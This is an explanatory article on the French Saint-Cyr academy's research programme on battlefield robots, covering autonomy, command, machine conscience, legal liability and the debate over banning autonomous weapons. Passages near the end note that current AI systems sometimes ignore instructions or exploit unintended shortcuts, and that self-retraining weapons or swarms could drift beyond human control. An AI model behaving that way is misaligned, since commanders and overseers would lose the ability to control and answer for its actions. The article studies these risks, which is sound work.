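# The Saint-Cyr research programme on the ethics and law of battlefield robots

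## How the programme began, who runs it and how it works

Since 2010 the research centre of the French army's officer academy, at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan in Brittany, has run a programme of conferences and books on the "robotisation of the battlefield". The organisers use this term for the spread of drones and ground robots, armed or not, through military units. The contributors ask how much a commander can hand over to a machine, who is legally responsible when a machine does harm, whether states should ban weapons that choose their own targets, and how robots would affect soldiers on foot. Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the centre, has been the programme's central figure. He has worked mostly with the jurist Ronan Doaré and with Didier Danet, a lecturer at the academy.

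All French army officers receive their initial training at the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. Its *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2023) lists 650 staff, 150 of them civilians, and more than 2,000 officer cadets a year. About half of the cadets stay for one to three years, and the others take courses of between three weeks and a year. The academy's research centre, CREC (also written CReC), turned 25 in 2023 and is the army's only research centre. It then had 42 permanent lecturers on secondment from civilian higher education, one research engineer and a group of associate researchers, in four departments and three smaller units called observatories. Its first duty is the quality of the cadets' teaching, and its second is research for the army, which includes leading debates on doctrine. Much of the programme's work is therefore meant for young officers who may one day command battlefield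 robots.

Three terms recur throughout. In teleoperation, a human controls the machine from a distance, as when an operator steers a bomb-disposal robot with a joystick. In automation, a machine carries out a fixed, predictable sequence once someone has started it, as a drone does when it flies home along a stored route because its battery is low. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its actions from what it senses, within limits that people set, though specialists dispute the term's exact meaning. A drone that finds its own way round obstacles it has never met has some autonomy.

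French officials sort weapons with such functions into two categories. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS, in French SALA) could select and attack targets without human intervention. A lethal weapon system with partial autonomy (SALIA) includes autonomous functions but remains under human command. The defence ministry's ethics committee set out the SALIA category in an opinion of 29 April 2021. *Intelligence Artificielle et commandement militaire* (2023), CReC Saint-Cyr's programme for a study day, paraphrases it as systems to which commanders agree to delegate some of the calculations behind decisions, within a general framework set by humans. The organisers also applied the label to non-lethal systems, although its L stands for *létal*. Both kinds of weapon come under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its main rules for attacks are distinction (between military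 targets and civilians), proportionality (no civilian harm that is excessive against the military gain) and precaution (all feasible care to spare civilians).

### Two study days in 2010

The programme began with two study days on the ethical and legal aspects of battlefield robotisation, held at the École militaire in Paris on 18 June and 14 December 2010. Doaré, then CREC's director, and de Boisboissel organised the December day. According to its timetable, CReC Saint-Cyr's *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010), the general commanding the schools opened the day, followed by Guy Teissier, chair of the National Assembly's defence committee. A captain from the ministry's legal affairs directorate reviewed the legal questions that ground robots were then raising.

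The rest of the morning covered manufacturers' views of the legal problems. Speakers from the robotics firm BA Systèmes and the aerospace group EADS were joined by a designer of very short-range drones and a barrister from Nantes. One talk covered how technical standards influence legal questions in civilian robotics, and another used real disasters to examine the legal problems robots would raise in similar ones. In the afternoon, academics and a lieutenant-colonel who specialised in the law of armed conflict discussed liability, humanitarian law and civil liberties in peacekeeping. Attendance cost manufacturers 30 euros. Éric Ghérardi, the schools' director general of teaching and research, closed with the prospects of the "research programme" on robotisation, so by the end of 2010 the organisers already saw the subject as ongoing work that would extend beyond the two meetings.

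Within a year, the papers from both days appeared in a 214-page book, *Les Robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011). Henri Hude, a philosopher, was an organiser in the programme's early period, but he is not a named editor of any later volume discussed below, and by 2022 he was not on the staff list of CREC's department of ethics and law.

The other three stayed. De Boisboissel was a research engineer in 2010 and still held that title in 2026. Over those years he organised conferences, edited books and wrote papers, and by March 2022 he also directed CREC's observatory on what new technologies mean for the armed forces. Doaré moved from the head of the centre to Ghérardi's old post, which he held in 2023. By then Stéphane Baudens was CREC's director. Danet co-edited three of the books between 2012 and 2015. In 2021 and 2022 he headed CREC's department on the changing nature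 of conflict (*Mutation des conflits*), which is separate from the department that houses de Boisboissel's observatory.

### From study day to edited volume

The method has hardly changed since. CREC chooses a question and invites officers, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers to a one- or two-day meeting. Each gives a short talk, with time for questions. The organisers or their colleagues then collect the papers, sometimes adding other texts, and a publisher outside the academy prints them, usually within a year or two. This quickly gets people who seldom meet to respond to one another, and it has given French officers a literature in their own language. Because the chapters are mostly invited speakers' talks developed for print, they contain legal analysis, professional experience and forecasts, but very little measurement.

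The next meeting, an international one, took place at Coëtquidan on 9 and 10 November 2011. A CREC department for "global action and land forces" hosted it, though by 2022 the centre no longer had a department of that name. Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel (2012) turned the meeting into a book of more than 300 pages, *La guerre robotisée*. They started from the premise that robots were already on the battlefield but command structures and strategy had not yet adapted to them. Associates of the centre were publishing on the subject at the same time. One of them, Tisseron (2012), examined what robots meant for land armies in *Robotique et guerres futures*, and saw the United States and Israel as ahead in the field.

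The programme then worked with an American partner, the US Army's Combat Studies Institute. In *Robots on the Battlefield*, a short notice for the US Army, Gott (2014) announced the institute's book of the same title and described it as a joint project with Saint-Cyr. The book (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014) was published at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. It made the French work available to English-speaking officers, which matters because the programme publishes mostly in French. It is weaker evidence of new research, because it reuses chapters from *La guerre robotisée* and from another collection, edited by Vaclav Krivanek and Alexandr Stefek.

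With *Drones et killer robots* (Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel, 2015), the programme began publishing with a university press in Rennes and addressing a wider public. The question in the book's subtitle is whether states should ban such machines. The editors covered policing, border surveillance and private life as well as the battlefield. They promised no definitive answer, but wanted readers to form an informed opinion and hoped to find the basis for rules that could prevent abuses.

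Autonomy then became the main theme. A conference on 8 December 2016, at the headquarters of the gendarmerie near Paris, discussed what people mean by "teleoperation" and "autonomy" in military robotics. The terms were apparently still unsettled six years into the programme. Another conference, on 6 February 2018, dealt with building legal and ethical norms into robotic weapons at the design stage. CReC Saint-Cyr's special issue of the journal *Revue Défense Nationale*, *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), contains the papers from both conferences. Its editors expected autonomy to dominate the following fifteen years as the drone had dominated the previous fifteen.

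*Les enjeux de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* (2022), by CReC Saint-Cyr and the Croix-Rouge française, is the most recent volume in the series. It came from a conference that CREC and the French Red Cross organised at the defence ministry on 9 November 2021. Soldiers, jurists, scientists, humanitarian workers and people from private firms spoke in four sessions, on the stakes of autonomy, the position of French diplomats and politicians, the conclusions of the ministry's ethics committee, and the case for stricter rules. Danet spoke on what law can do about autonomy in weapons. The book's summary dates both organisers' involvement to 2010, though the timetable for the one-day event that December lists no Red Cross speaker. As co-organiser in 2021, the Red Cross, which has a humanitarian mandate, had a say in framing the questions.

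### Enhanced soldiers, AI and a smaller place for robots

While these books were appearing, the same people began studying two related subjects. In 2015 CREC started work on the enhanced soldier, a soldier whose abilities are raised by equipment, drugs or other techniques. Its main partner in this work is the armed forces' biomedical research institute (IRBA), with which it has held conferences on sleep, stress and neuroscience. The work follows the same method as the robot days, including special issues of *Revue Défense Nationale*.

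The work on AI began in 2019 with support from Nexter, a maker of armoured vehicles and artillery. Nexter supported study days on AI in defence generally (January 2019), the mass of data from the battlefield (December 2020), "behavioural engineering" (November 2021), and AI and military command (September 2023). De Boisboissel and Bruno Ricaud, an AI expert at Nexter, were the scientific organisers of the 2023 day.

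By then the official description of the centre's work no longer gave robotisation a separate place. CReC Saint-Cyr (2022), in its activity report for 2021 and 2022, puts de Boisboissel's observatory in the department of ethics and law. It lists eight current research programmes for that department, which include the ethical and legal questions of the enhanced soldier and of AI but not robotisation.

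The work continued, but as a topic within broader programmes. The same report records the 2021 conference with the Red Cross and an article on lethal autonomy by de Boisboissel and Danet in the defence magazine *DSI*. De Boisboissel also wrote a chapter with a colonel on the commander's place in autonomous robotic systems, carried out a study with GICAT, the trade association of France's land-armaments industry, and was to report on field exercises with drones in June 2022. The academy still presents the centre's publications on robotisation as pioneering, and in 2023 it named the autonomy of weapon systems among the themes that prepare cadets for future operations.

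Danet's department also shows this shift. Its four themes were leadership, the aftermath of conflict, cyberdefence and information warfare, and writing about war. Automated weapons come up under leadership, as one of several things that may alter what it means to command. Most of Danet's own talks and chapters in those two years concerned digital sovereignty and conflict in cyberspace, but he continued to work on the older subject. Besides the article and the talk at the Red Cross conference, he spoke in Budapest in May 2022 on whether ethical principles and legal provisions on autonomous weapons can be reconciled.

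The observatory has remained active since. On 14 November 2024 it held a study day on AI and simulation. The programme (CReC Saint-Cyr, 2024) again lists Ricaud as a co-organiser, now for KNDS France, the new name of Nexter. Speakers discussed robots as things to simulate, including the coordination of several robots at once and the use of AI to test doctrine for drone swarms. A month later it held a day with IRBA on group behaviour (CReC Saint-Cyr, *Neurosciences et monde militaire*, 2024). An undated internship notice for the winter of 2024 to 2025, CReC Saint-Cyr's *Participation au lancement d'un projet de recherche*, describes a new project on raising the performance of whole military groups, with robotics as one of several technologies. In early 2026 de Boisboissel, still the observatory's director, was due to give webinars on the enhanced soldier and on trust in AI, according to *Nouvelles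 technologies et enjeux de défense et de sécurité nationale*, the programme of a regional education network, the Trinôme de l'académie de Normandie. None of these events has the robotisation of the battlefield as its main subject.

A planned testing platform may make robots central to the programme again, this time as objects to test. The Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (2025) described plans to combine its laboratories and workshops into one research and testing platform, listing robotics first among the fields it would serve. The project was still being developed in March 2025, when the academy owned 18 small observation drones for training. If the platform works as planned, CREC could run trials, having mostly held debates so far.

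### An army centre with industrial sponsors

The programme's independence is open to question because CREC belongs to the institution whose future weapons it discusses. The internship notice says CREC aims to produce knowledge for military staffs, feed the academy's teaching and do research that the scientific community recognises, but what is useful to a general staff is not always what an academic critic would write. Manufacturers also have an interest, as companies finance some of CREC's seven research chairs through donations. Safran backs the chair on the enhanced soldier, Thales the one on cyberdefence, and Nexter and Naval Group the one on AI. The Fondation Saint-Cyr, which also supported publication of the 2022 volume, hosts some of the chairs.

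The 2023 study day on AI shows how closely the programme can work with a sponsor. Nexter was the event's partner and supplied one of its two scientific organisers. Its staff spoke in the sessions, its director of innovation sat on the closing panel about weapon system design, and over lunch the company showed its decision-support software alongside other firms' products. This involvement does not prove that a sponsor changed anyone's conclusions, and is more likely to affect which questions are discussed. A meeting planned with a manufacturer will tend to focus on how officers can command autonomous systems well, and spend less time on whether the army should buy them.

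The known industrial ties are looser for robotisation itself. They consist of the 2010 attendance fee, the manufacturers among the speakers and the joint study with GICAT, and there is no company chair in the subject. State policy has a stronger influence. The summary of the 2022 volume opens with a promise by Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, that France would not let "killer robots" emerge and would keep a human in the loop. It then distinguishes clearly between such weapons and machines with a degree of autonomy, which it calls indispensable. Opponents of autonomous weapons would dispute both the distinction and the claim that these machines are indispensable, but the summary makes both the starting point for the debate.

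Papers from the centre may carry a disclaimer. For example, *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (de Boisboissel, 2022), an essay on how robots might affect infantrymen, states on its first page that it is not an official position of the army. The disclaimer lets the author speculate without committing the army to what he writes. It does not show that an author paid by the army has no stake in his conclusions, and it does not mention sponsors.

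The programme has some real checks on narrowness: most of CREC's permanent researchers come on secondment from civilian higher education, outside publishers print the books, and the Red Cross helped to shape the 2021 conference. These are weaker checks on the arguments themselves, because the organisers choose the speakers and often edit the resulting publications. The programme is most reliable as evidence of how French officers, military lawyers and arms engineers think about robots. Its claims about what robots can do or what the law should allow need outside support.

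## Autonomy, the commander and the idea of a machine conscience

CReC Saint-Cyr published the papers of its December 2016 conference under a title that still ended in a question, *de quoi parle-t-on ?* ("what are we talking about?"). The question was reasonable, because people could argue about a ban on autonomous weapons without having the same machine in mind. In March of that year, de Boisboissel (2016), in *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, had defended "lethal autonomous weapon systems" against more than 1,000 researchers and public figures who wanted to outlaw them. The machines he defended could not act on their own initiative. An officer would configure them, switch on their "autonomous shooting mode" and be able to switch it off again. Under the later French categories, such a weapon looks more like a SALIA, which stays under human command, than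 a SALA, but at the time one word covered both.

### Three modes at one guard post

Suppose a ground robot with a camera and a machine gun guards the gate of a small post at night, and a figure walks towards the fence. Under teleoperation, a soldier in a bunker watches the video, judges whether the figure is a threat, and fires or holds fire. The robot keeps the soldier out of danger but makes no decisions, and its gun is useless if the radio link fails.

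Under automation, an officer decides in advance, perhaps earlier the same day, how the system will respond to a whole class of events. Anything that crosses a line near the fence sets off a siren, then a recorded warning and then, if the officer has allowed it, a burst of fire. The sequence is the same for an attacker, a lost farmer or a cow, because nobody judges each case as it happens.

An autonomous robot might move to get a better view, compare a figure's shape and movements with patterns from its training, and choose between warning, waiting, calling the guard and firing. The officer has set the task, the sector, the hours and the permitted actions. Within those limits the machine selects who counts as a threat, and the officer cannot know beforehand exactly what it will select. A robot can also be autonomous in only some functions, for instance patrolling on its own while a soldier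 controls the weapon, so who decides must be established separately for each function.

Existing weapons are still hard to classify. De Boisboissel's examples include the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that automatically detects, identifies and tracks intruders under human supervision. In *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, the computer scientist Ganascia (2018) mentions guns on South Korea's border that reportedly sound an alarm, give a warning and fire when they detect movement. He classes these guns, like landmines, as simple automation.

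The armed forces' joint concept of July 2018 used yet another classification, dividing automated systems into supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones, according to *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*, an essay on the French military affairs site Theatrum Belli. This makes autonomy a degree of automation, whereas the conference had treated the two as distinct. *Systèmes autonomes sur le théâtre de combat aéroterrestre* (2025), an infographic from the French strategic studies institute FMES, uses the same three grades.

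Ganascia traced much of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and strictly describes a being that makes its own laws. A car that was autonomous in this sense might refuse to take its owner to the swimming pool because the parking is awkward. The cars that engineers call autonomous accept the destination and work out how to reach it. Ganascia calls this automatism, meaning a chain of physical causes with no human in it. No responsible soldier would want a weapon that chose its own enemies, because it would be too unpredictable.

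Ganascia found the same ambiguity in the usual definition of a SALA as a weapon that "selects" its targets. If selecting means reacting to whatever fits a criterion people set in advance, a mine already does it. If it means deciding whom to fight, nobody in 2018 could explain how to build such a weapon. He concluded that the fear of a revolution in warfare had little basis.

The distinction is useful, but the conclusion goes too far. The 2015 open letter gave as an example armed quadcopters that hunt down people who meet pre-defined criteria, and such a drone needs no laws of its own to be dangerous. The guard robot, too, belongs somewhere between the mine and the disobedient car. Its goal comes from an officer, but the officer can foresee much less of its behaviour than of a mine's. Nor does everyone in the ministry share Ganascia's view that there has been no technological revolution. Bertrand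 Rondepierre, head of its AI agency, told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale in early 2025 that AI was a real technological break in every application of interest to the forces. (An agency head could hardly say less.)

Ganascia did see one valuable use for automatic systems. When acceleration makes a fighter pilot black out, an autopilot can hold course and altitude until the pilot recovers. The machine then helps a human carry out their own intentions, which is autonomy in the strict sense.

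### What the commander keeps

In the 2018 volume, Guillaume Venard and de Boisboissel argued that robotic weapon systems must keep a place for the military commander. In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire*, de Boisboissel (2019) restated their main argument that a commander has no use for a robot that follows its own rules and objectives, disobeys, or acts outside the framework it was given. In this view, the robot must obey orders because the commander issues them, gives the action its meaning and is responsible for it.

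De Boisboissel's 2016 article describes what this would involve in practice. The commander does most of the work before any shot is fired. Once specialists have certified the machine's programming, a trained officer configures it for the threat, the rules of engagement and the tactical situation, then decides when to activate it, for a limited time and in a limited area. The officer can delegate only the individual decision to fire, and only against attacks too numerous or too fast for human reactions, or in places that are hostile or hard for people to reach. Such weapons suit the air, the sea, deserts and underground spaces, but not towns, where a machine would struggle to interpret people's behaviour.

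The same officers must also be able to cancel the firing mode at any moment over a direct link, and the mode must shut itself off if the link develops a fault. A black box records every decision to fire. Under these rules, the commander of an isolated desert post might activate the guard robot's firing mode in one sector during a mass attack, while the commander of a post in a town would leave firing to a soldier.

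The recall rule is weaker than it looks. De Boisboissel permits the autonomous mode because people react too slowly to certain attacks. For the same reason, an officer with an off switch will be too slow to stop a particular shot and can only prevent later ones. The automatic shut-off protects bystanders, but an enemy who can jam the radio link could use it to disarm the post just before an assault. De Boisboissel calls for back-up links but does not explain how they would survive jamming.

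De Boisboissel also wanted to prohibit self-learning in the detection, acquisition and discrimination of targets, and to let only formally verified software activate a lethal system. This rule needs refining because it does not distinguish robots that keep learning in use from those that engineers trained beforehand, tested and then froze. A guard robot that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the machine that specialists certified. A frozen system will at least stay the same, though nobody wrote out its criteria line by line. Read strictly, the rule would exclude most modern image recognition, which a robot needs to tell a rifle from a shovel.

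The argument from obedience has a similar gap. It rules out only machines that are autonomous in Ganascia's strict sense, which no army wants anyway. It does not cover the harder case of a machine that follows every order and still does something its commander did not foresee. For such a machine, the argument for command rests on the responsibility that the commander accepts by activating it.

### The 2019 essay on artificial conscience

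In his 2019 essay, de Boisboissel asked whether a machine could have a conscience of its own. The essay first appeared in *Noosphère*, a review devoted to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The French word *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience, and he uses it in both senses.

De Boisboissel starts with two senses of consciousness from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. The first is wakefulness, which ranges from alertness through sleep to coma. A machine's equivalent is being switched on, with its sensors powered and its processor handling data. The second is access, when a piece of information enters awareness. De Boisboissel thinks the comparison with machines already fails at this second sense, because a machine can at most sort, store and correlate information. He adds a third sense, awareness of one's choices and judgement of one's acts. For a military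 machine, this would mean weighing the moral consequences of an action and checking it against the rules of engagement and humanitarian law. He considers it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to turn moral rules into algorithms.

He denies machines the second sense on the grounds that moral judgement needs interpretation, which no one can put into equations. But that is an argument about the third sense. A person can be aware of a red light without making a moral judgement, so a machine's inability to make one would not show that it lacks awareness.

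Most of the essay compares a soldier's awareness with a machine's. Hunger translates easily into a low battery, cold into a temperature outside the components' tolerance, and fatigue into a predicted breakdown after so many hours of use. A machine can know the range of its weapons, estimate a manoeuvre's chance of success and perhaps analyse terrain better than a person. De Boisboissel says it lacks the sense of belonging to a unit, trust in comrades, the "feel" of the ground and the ability to invent a new method when a plan fails. He says it also lacks mistrust, on which the perception of threat depends, since a smiling man may be hostile, an angry man may be harmless, and a child may aim a toy gun.

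He illustrates intuition with the story of a cavalry officer, Captain Clément H., who led a platoon on an armoured raid in a French-speaking African city in 2011. After more than an hour of fighting, the area seemed calm and the platoon had orders to advance. The officer was uneasy and sent a vehicle to check a crossroads about fifty metres ahead. The crew reported it clear, but he sent them back, even though a superior was pressing for speed. This time they found an enemy armoured vehicle waiting, which the platoon destroyed. The story shows the value of a second look, but it is weak evidence that no machine could have such hunches. It is a single case, remembered because the hunch was right, and a cautious program could also order a second check.

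### Could a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

De Boisboissel concedes that if programmers could turn humanitarian law into algorithms, a machine might respect it better than a human, because stress, anger, fear and the desire for revenge would not affect it. *Robots létaux autonomes*, an article in the French foreign ministry journal *Les Carnets du CAPS*, cites Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 civilians in November 2005 in revenge for an attack on their convoy. The article adds that feelings play a part in morality as well as in atrocities, so the argument can also be used against machines.

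De Boisboissel expects machines to follow law but never grasp morality. His argument depends on treating law as a set of fixed rules and morality as something that cannot be reduced to them. Some law does consist of rules that programmers can code, such as a ban on firing at the coordinates of a hospital, outside a sector or after a set hour. Proportionality is harder to code because it requires weighing harm to civilians against military gain, and the two have no common unit. Even distinction can require judging intentions, as with the child and the toy gun.

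The law also refers openly to morality. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher at the University of Namur and associate researcher at CREC, points to the Martens clause, which protects people in cases that treaties do not cover by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. In a passage that de Boisboissel quotes, Lambert says that moral evaluation considers the act, its context and the intention behind it, and that one must sometimes step outside the existing rules to save their spirit. No program can contain a complete set of rules for when to do that. If Lambert is right, the difficulty of coding morality also makes the law difficult to code.

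The concession therefore holds only in a narrower form. A machine could usefully block fire that breaks a simple rule, however angry the soldier at the controls, but a human would still have to judge the shots that no simple rule forbids. Even this limited role conflicts with de Boisboissel's demand that machines obey their commanders totally, though he notes that the French soldier's code requires soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. A totally obedient robot would carry out an order that a commander gives in anger, even though it feels no anger itself.

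### Fast combat and the commander's desk

The guard post has one robot and one officer, whereas Lambert, in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, considers combat between large numbers of networked machines that move at great speed and strike in several places at once. He thinks such an attack would exceed human perception and reasoning, even with computer aids. Corman and Lavernhe (2026) offer some support in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte ?*, where they expect autonomous systems to make naval warfare still faster, more destructive and more decisive.

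Lambert fears two kinds of failure. Large groups of interacting machines can develop collective behaviour that nobody designed, as small disturbances reinforce themselves and grow. A weapon that retrains itself during a fight, without supervision, may also drift from the purpose its users gave it. States that use such weapons may therefore lose control of them, but states that give them up may be threatened by an enemy who has them. De Boisboissel treats the mass attack as the main justification for autonomous fire, whereas Lambert considers autonomy most dangerous there. Lambert's argument is theoretical, based on the physics of complex systems and a mathematician's book about collapse rather than on trials of armed swarms, but testing robots one at a time would miss the risk it describes.

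Lambert first proposes diplomacy, with legal review of new weapons before states build them and an international system for detecting threats, perhaps modelled on the one that monitors nuclear tests. He also accepts robotic defences, as long as they act as the authorities that deployed them intended and people can trace who was responsible. These measures ease the dilemma but do not remove it. If an enemy stays outside the agreements, the defender again needs machines that are faster than people but still under human control, and Lambert leaves open how to divide the work between people and machines.

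The September 2023 study day on AI and command returned to this problem. CReC Saint-Cyr's programme for the day used the swarm as its main example of delegation. A commander cannot steer every robot, so software pilots the individual machines while the commander directs the group. It is unclear, however, how anyone can control a system built for instant reaction when a unit's survival may depend on a few thousandths of a second.

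The organisers also raised questions about the chain of command. French officers work by subsidiarity, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose the means. If machines pass information directly to one another, the levels in between may lose their role. The organisers asked what level of control to set up and where to place it. They also worried that officers who rely on advice from an AI might accept the AI's proposal by default, or end up as specialised operators. A Nexter ergonomist spoke about why and how to keep a human in the decision loop, and a lieutenant-colonel spoke about what commanders of robotic units need, such as explanations of a system's behaviour.

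In the 2016 model, the human decides first and the machine acts within that decision. AI decision aids complicate this because they select the options before the commander decides, so the commander may sign an order without having shaped it. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence department institute in Hawaii, calls this danger a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedures let leaders feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own act. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not prevent this.

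### The 2019 claims in 2026

De Boisboissel's forecasts about timing have held up fairly well. He expected machines that actively perceive their surroundings and the dangers in them within about five years, and AI that helps commanders to decide within about ten. According to FMES, one operator could supervise several drones by 2025, which implies that the drones handle much of the flying themselves. Decision aids came earlier than he expected, at least as products like those shown at the 2023 study day, though a demonstration at a stand does not prove that they help in battle.

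His claims about what machines can never do have held up less well. He wrote that they could not be creative outside the limits people set for them. AI systems in 2026 produce mathematical proofs and software using methods nobody specified, although people usually still set the task. He also quoted a claim from the chapter with Venard that a machine could never understand a human brain able to bluff and lie. But Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten four professionals in January 2017 at poker, which depends on bluffing. It is no longer safe to assume that an enemy's machine cannot surprise or deceive.

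Total obedience now looks doubtful too. De Boisboissel assumed that designers could build a machine so that it stayed within its limits. Today's most capable systems learn much of their behaviour in training, and they sometimes ignore instructions or find shortcuts that their developers did not intend. They can do this without having a will of their own, and a commander would face the same problem whether or not anyone called it disobedience.

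None of this makes a machine a moral agent. A system can describe the rule of proportionality correctly, and even apply it well in test cases, without being answerable for a death. However, de Boisboissel's arguments against machine moral agency are uneven. He says that machines have no soul, which no experiment could test, and he ends with a passage from a book on near-death experiences claiming that scientists have no idea how brain cells could produce thoughts. If so, scientists also cannot rule out that other materials might produce them.

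Responsibility is a stronger reason for keeping a human commander than the limits of machines, which keep changing. A court can try an officer and an army can dismiss one, but neither can do anything comparable to a guard robot, however capable it is. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* raises the question of how long the human-in-the-loop rule will last as AI improves, and recalls that France first refused to arm its drones and then armed them. If officers defend the rule by arguing that machines cannot perceive, invent or bluff, each technical advance will weaken it.

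## Legal responsibility and the question of a ban

To hold a commander responsible for a robot's actions, a court needs to know which rules apply and what counts as fault. The December 2010 study day began with this problem. CReC Saint-Cyr's timetable lists talks on who is liable when an army uses ground robots, how robots affect humanitarian law, and how drones and ground robots compare in international law. The comparison mattered because aviation rules already covered drones, while ground robots had no similar rules and would work closer to civilians. Manufacturers wanted to know what a firm would be liable for when several drones and ground robots acted together, and whether lawyers could extend their thinking about very light drones (under 25 kg) to ground robots.

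### A death at the guard post

A hypothetical case shows how these questions are connected. An armed robot guarding a small post at night shoots and kills a farmer who has come to the fence to look for a goat.

If a soldier steers a robot and fires its gun, the law is the same as for a rifle. Danet argued this in *Le droit des robots* (2017), a special issue of the *Revue de la Gendarmerie nationale* on robots and the law. He wrote that the distance between an American Reaper drone's crew and the battlefield does not change the legal nature of the strike. An operator who knowingly shoots a civilian has committed a war crime. One who honestly mistakes a civilian's stick for a rifle probably has not, although investigators can ask whether the operator took proper care.

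If the robot was in its autonomous mode, no operator chose to shoot the farmer, so the next person to consider is the commander who switched that mode on. De Boisboissel wrote in 2016 that a commander who deployed autonomous weapons in breach of humanitarian law would face a court like any other officer. French law supports him on this point. According to the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), military discipline makes the command fully responsible for its orders, and soldiers' special protection from prosecution does not cover war crimes. If the commander activated the gun on market day, knowing that farmers would cross the sector, a prosecutor has grounds to charge the commander.

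Responsibility is harder to assign if the commander did everything properly. The sector was normally empty, specialists had certified the machine, and the software misread a stick. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this commander had neither. A superior can also answer for crimes that subordinates commit, but a robot cannot commit a crime. *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), by the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, is the main French statement of the opposing case. The coalition, which then had 85 member organisations, objects first that such weapons cannot satisfy the Martens clause or the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and then raises this problem of responsibility. It argues that programmers and commanders would be only partly responsible, because nobody can expect them to foresee everything an activated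 robot does, and that victims would almost certainly have no recourse.

The black box that de Boisboissel proposed would show who switched on the firing mode and when. That could help to convict a reckless commander, but it would not solve this problem, because it cannot prove an intention that nobody had. In his article for the Revue de la Gendarmerie nationale, he compares the commander to a dog owner, who is responsible for the animal's training as well as for the damage it does. Commanders would therefore have to supervise the machine's learning and its later updates. Yet he also explains that nobody can trace exactly how a deep neural network reaches a decision, and that officers may therefore fear being unable to answer for it. Unlike a dog owner, who knows the dog, an officer who receives a trained robot has to trust other people's tests, so responsibility for the training belongs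 more naturally with those who did it and those who approved the result.

Responsibility may also fall on the manufacturer. Fabrice Lorvo, a lawyer writing about civilian robots in the same special issue, expected long disputes among the many firms that design and maintain a single machine. He wanted a black box that also recorded the logic behind each decision. In the 2015 volume on drones and killer robots, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David proposed ways to register robots and trace how firms made each one. These measures would help investigators find a faulty sensor or a bad update. But if the equipment worked as specified, the firm can argue that the army is responsible because it wrote the specification.

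The last party that might be held responsible is the state. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and a claim against it does not depend on convicting anyone. This is a good reply to the charge that nobody would be responsible, but such claims are mostly a matter between states. The farmer's family would struggle to win in a French court. In July 2010 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled on a claim over barges stranded on the Danube after NATO bombed its bridges. It held that military operations cannot by their nature make the state liable unless a law provides for it. The army might still offer the family money without being obliged to.

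Some people have suggested making robots liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a special legal personality for civilian robots. De Boisboissel rejects the idea for military ones. He argues that users would blame the machine, just as pit bull owners would plead innocence if their dogs were legal persons, and that armies could be tempted to buy more robots for the same reason. Engineers can also copy a robot without limit, and would copy its legal responsibility with it. An army that captured a robot might have to decide whether the robot was a prisoner of war. Lorvo adds that robots own nothing with which to pay a victim.

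### The dispute over a legal vacuum

In his introduction to the 2015 volume by Doaré and colleagues, Danet called the fear of a "legal vacuum" inept. He pointed out that judges applied the French Civil Code's articles on fault to road accidents, even though the articles are older than the motor car. He added that dividing the blame after a robot accident might be complicated, as it is after medical and industrial accidents. Doaré contributed chapters on liability and on public law, and other chapters covered humanitarian law. Danet concluded from these chapters that most of the useful answers were already available.

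Danet is right that robots do not operate outside the law, but the history of the car supports a weaker conclusion than his. General law governed cars from the beginning but served their victims badly for decades. Fault was so hard to prove that in 1930 France's highest civil court made the keepers of cars liable without it. Parliament still had to pass a special law in 1985 to secure compensation for most people injured on the roads. The Assemblée nationale's 2020 report on autonomous weapons is closer to this view than to Danet's. It says that existing tools for assigning liability could apply in theory, but not without difficulty.

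*Tuer sans décider* (La Grande Conversation, 2026) raises a more philosophical objection. Rules presuppose an accountable decision-maker, and nobody can punish, deter or reform a machine. If no human decides, the rules remain in the manuals but no longer apply to anyone. This is only partly true at the guard post, because the commander must still obey the rules on when and where to activate the gun. But nobody can carry out a soldier's duty to hold fire in case of doubt at the moment the gun fires. The army would have to replace that duty with an earlier one, such as never activating the mode where doubt is likely.

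### The case against a ban

In his 2016 reply to the open letter, de Boisboissel denied that there was a legal gap and gave two practical arguments against a ban. Civilian firms were developing software to recognise people in shops and dangerous areas, and armies could easily adapt it, so he thought it "complicated and delusional" to prohibit such uses. He also feared that a ban would hold back work on countermeasures against an enemy's autonomous weapons.

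The Campagne contre les robots tueurs answers with precedents. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and civilian laser research continued. The Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines greatly reduced the number of victims, and the coalition believes that the stigma of a ban also affects manufacturers, investors and states that never sign. These cases show that a ban can cover one use of a technology without restricting others. The countermeasures argument is also weak, since the chemical weapons treaty allows research on protection.

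Checking compliance with a ban would be much harder than it is with mines. A guard robot looks the same whether a soldier or its software fires the gun, and its owner could switch from one to the other with an update. Bans can also weaken when states feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

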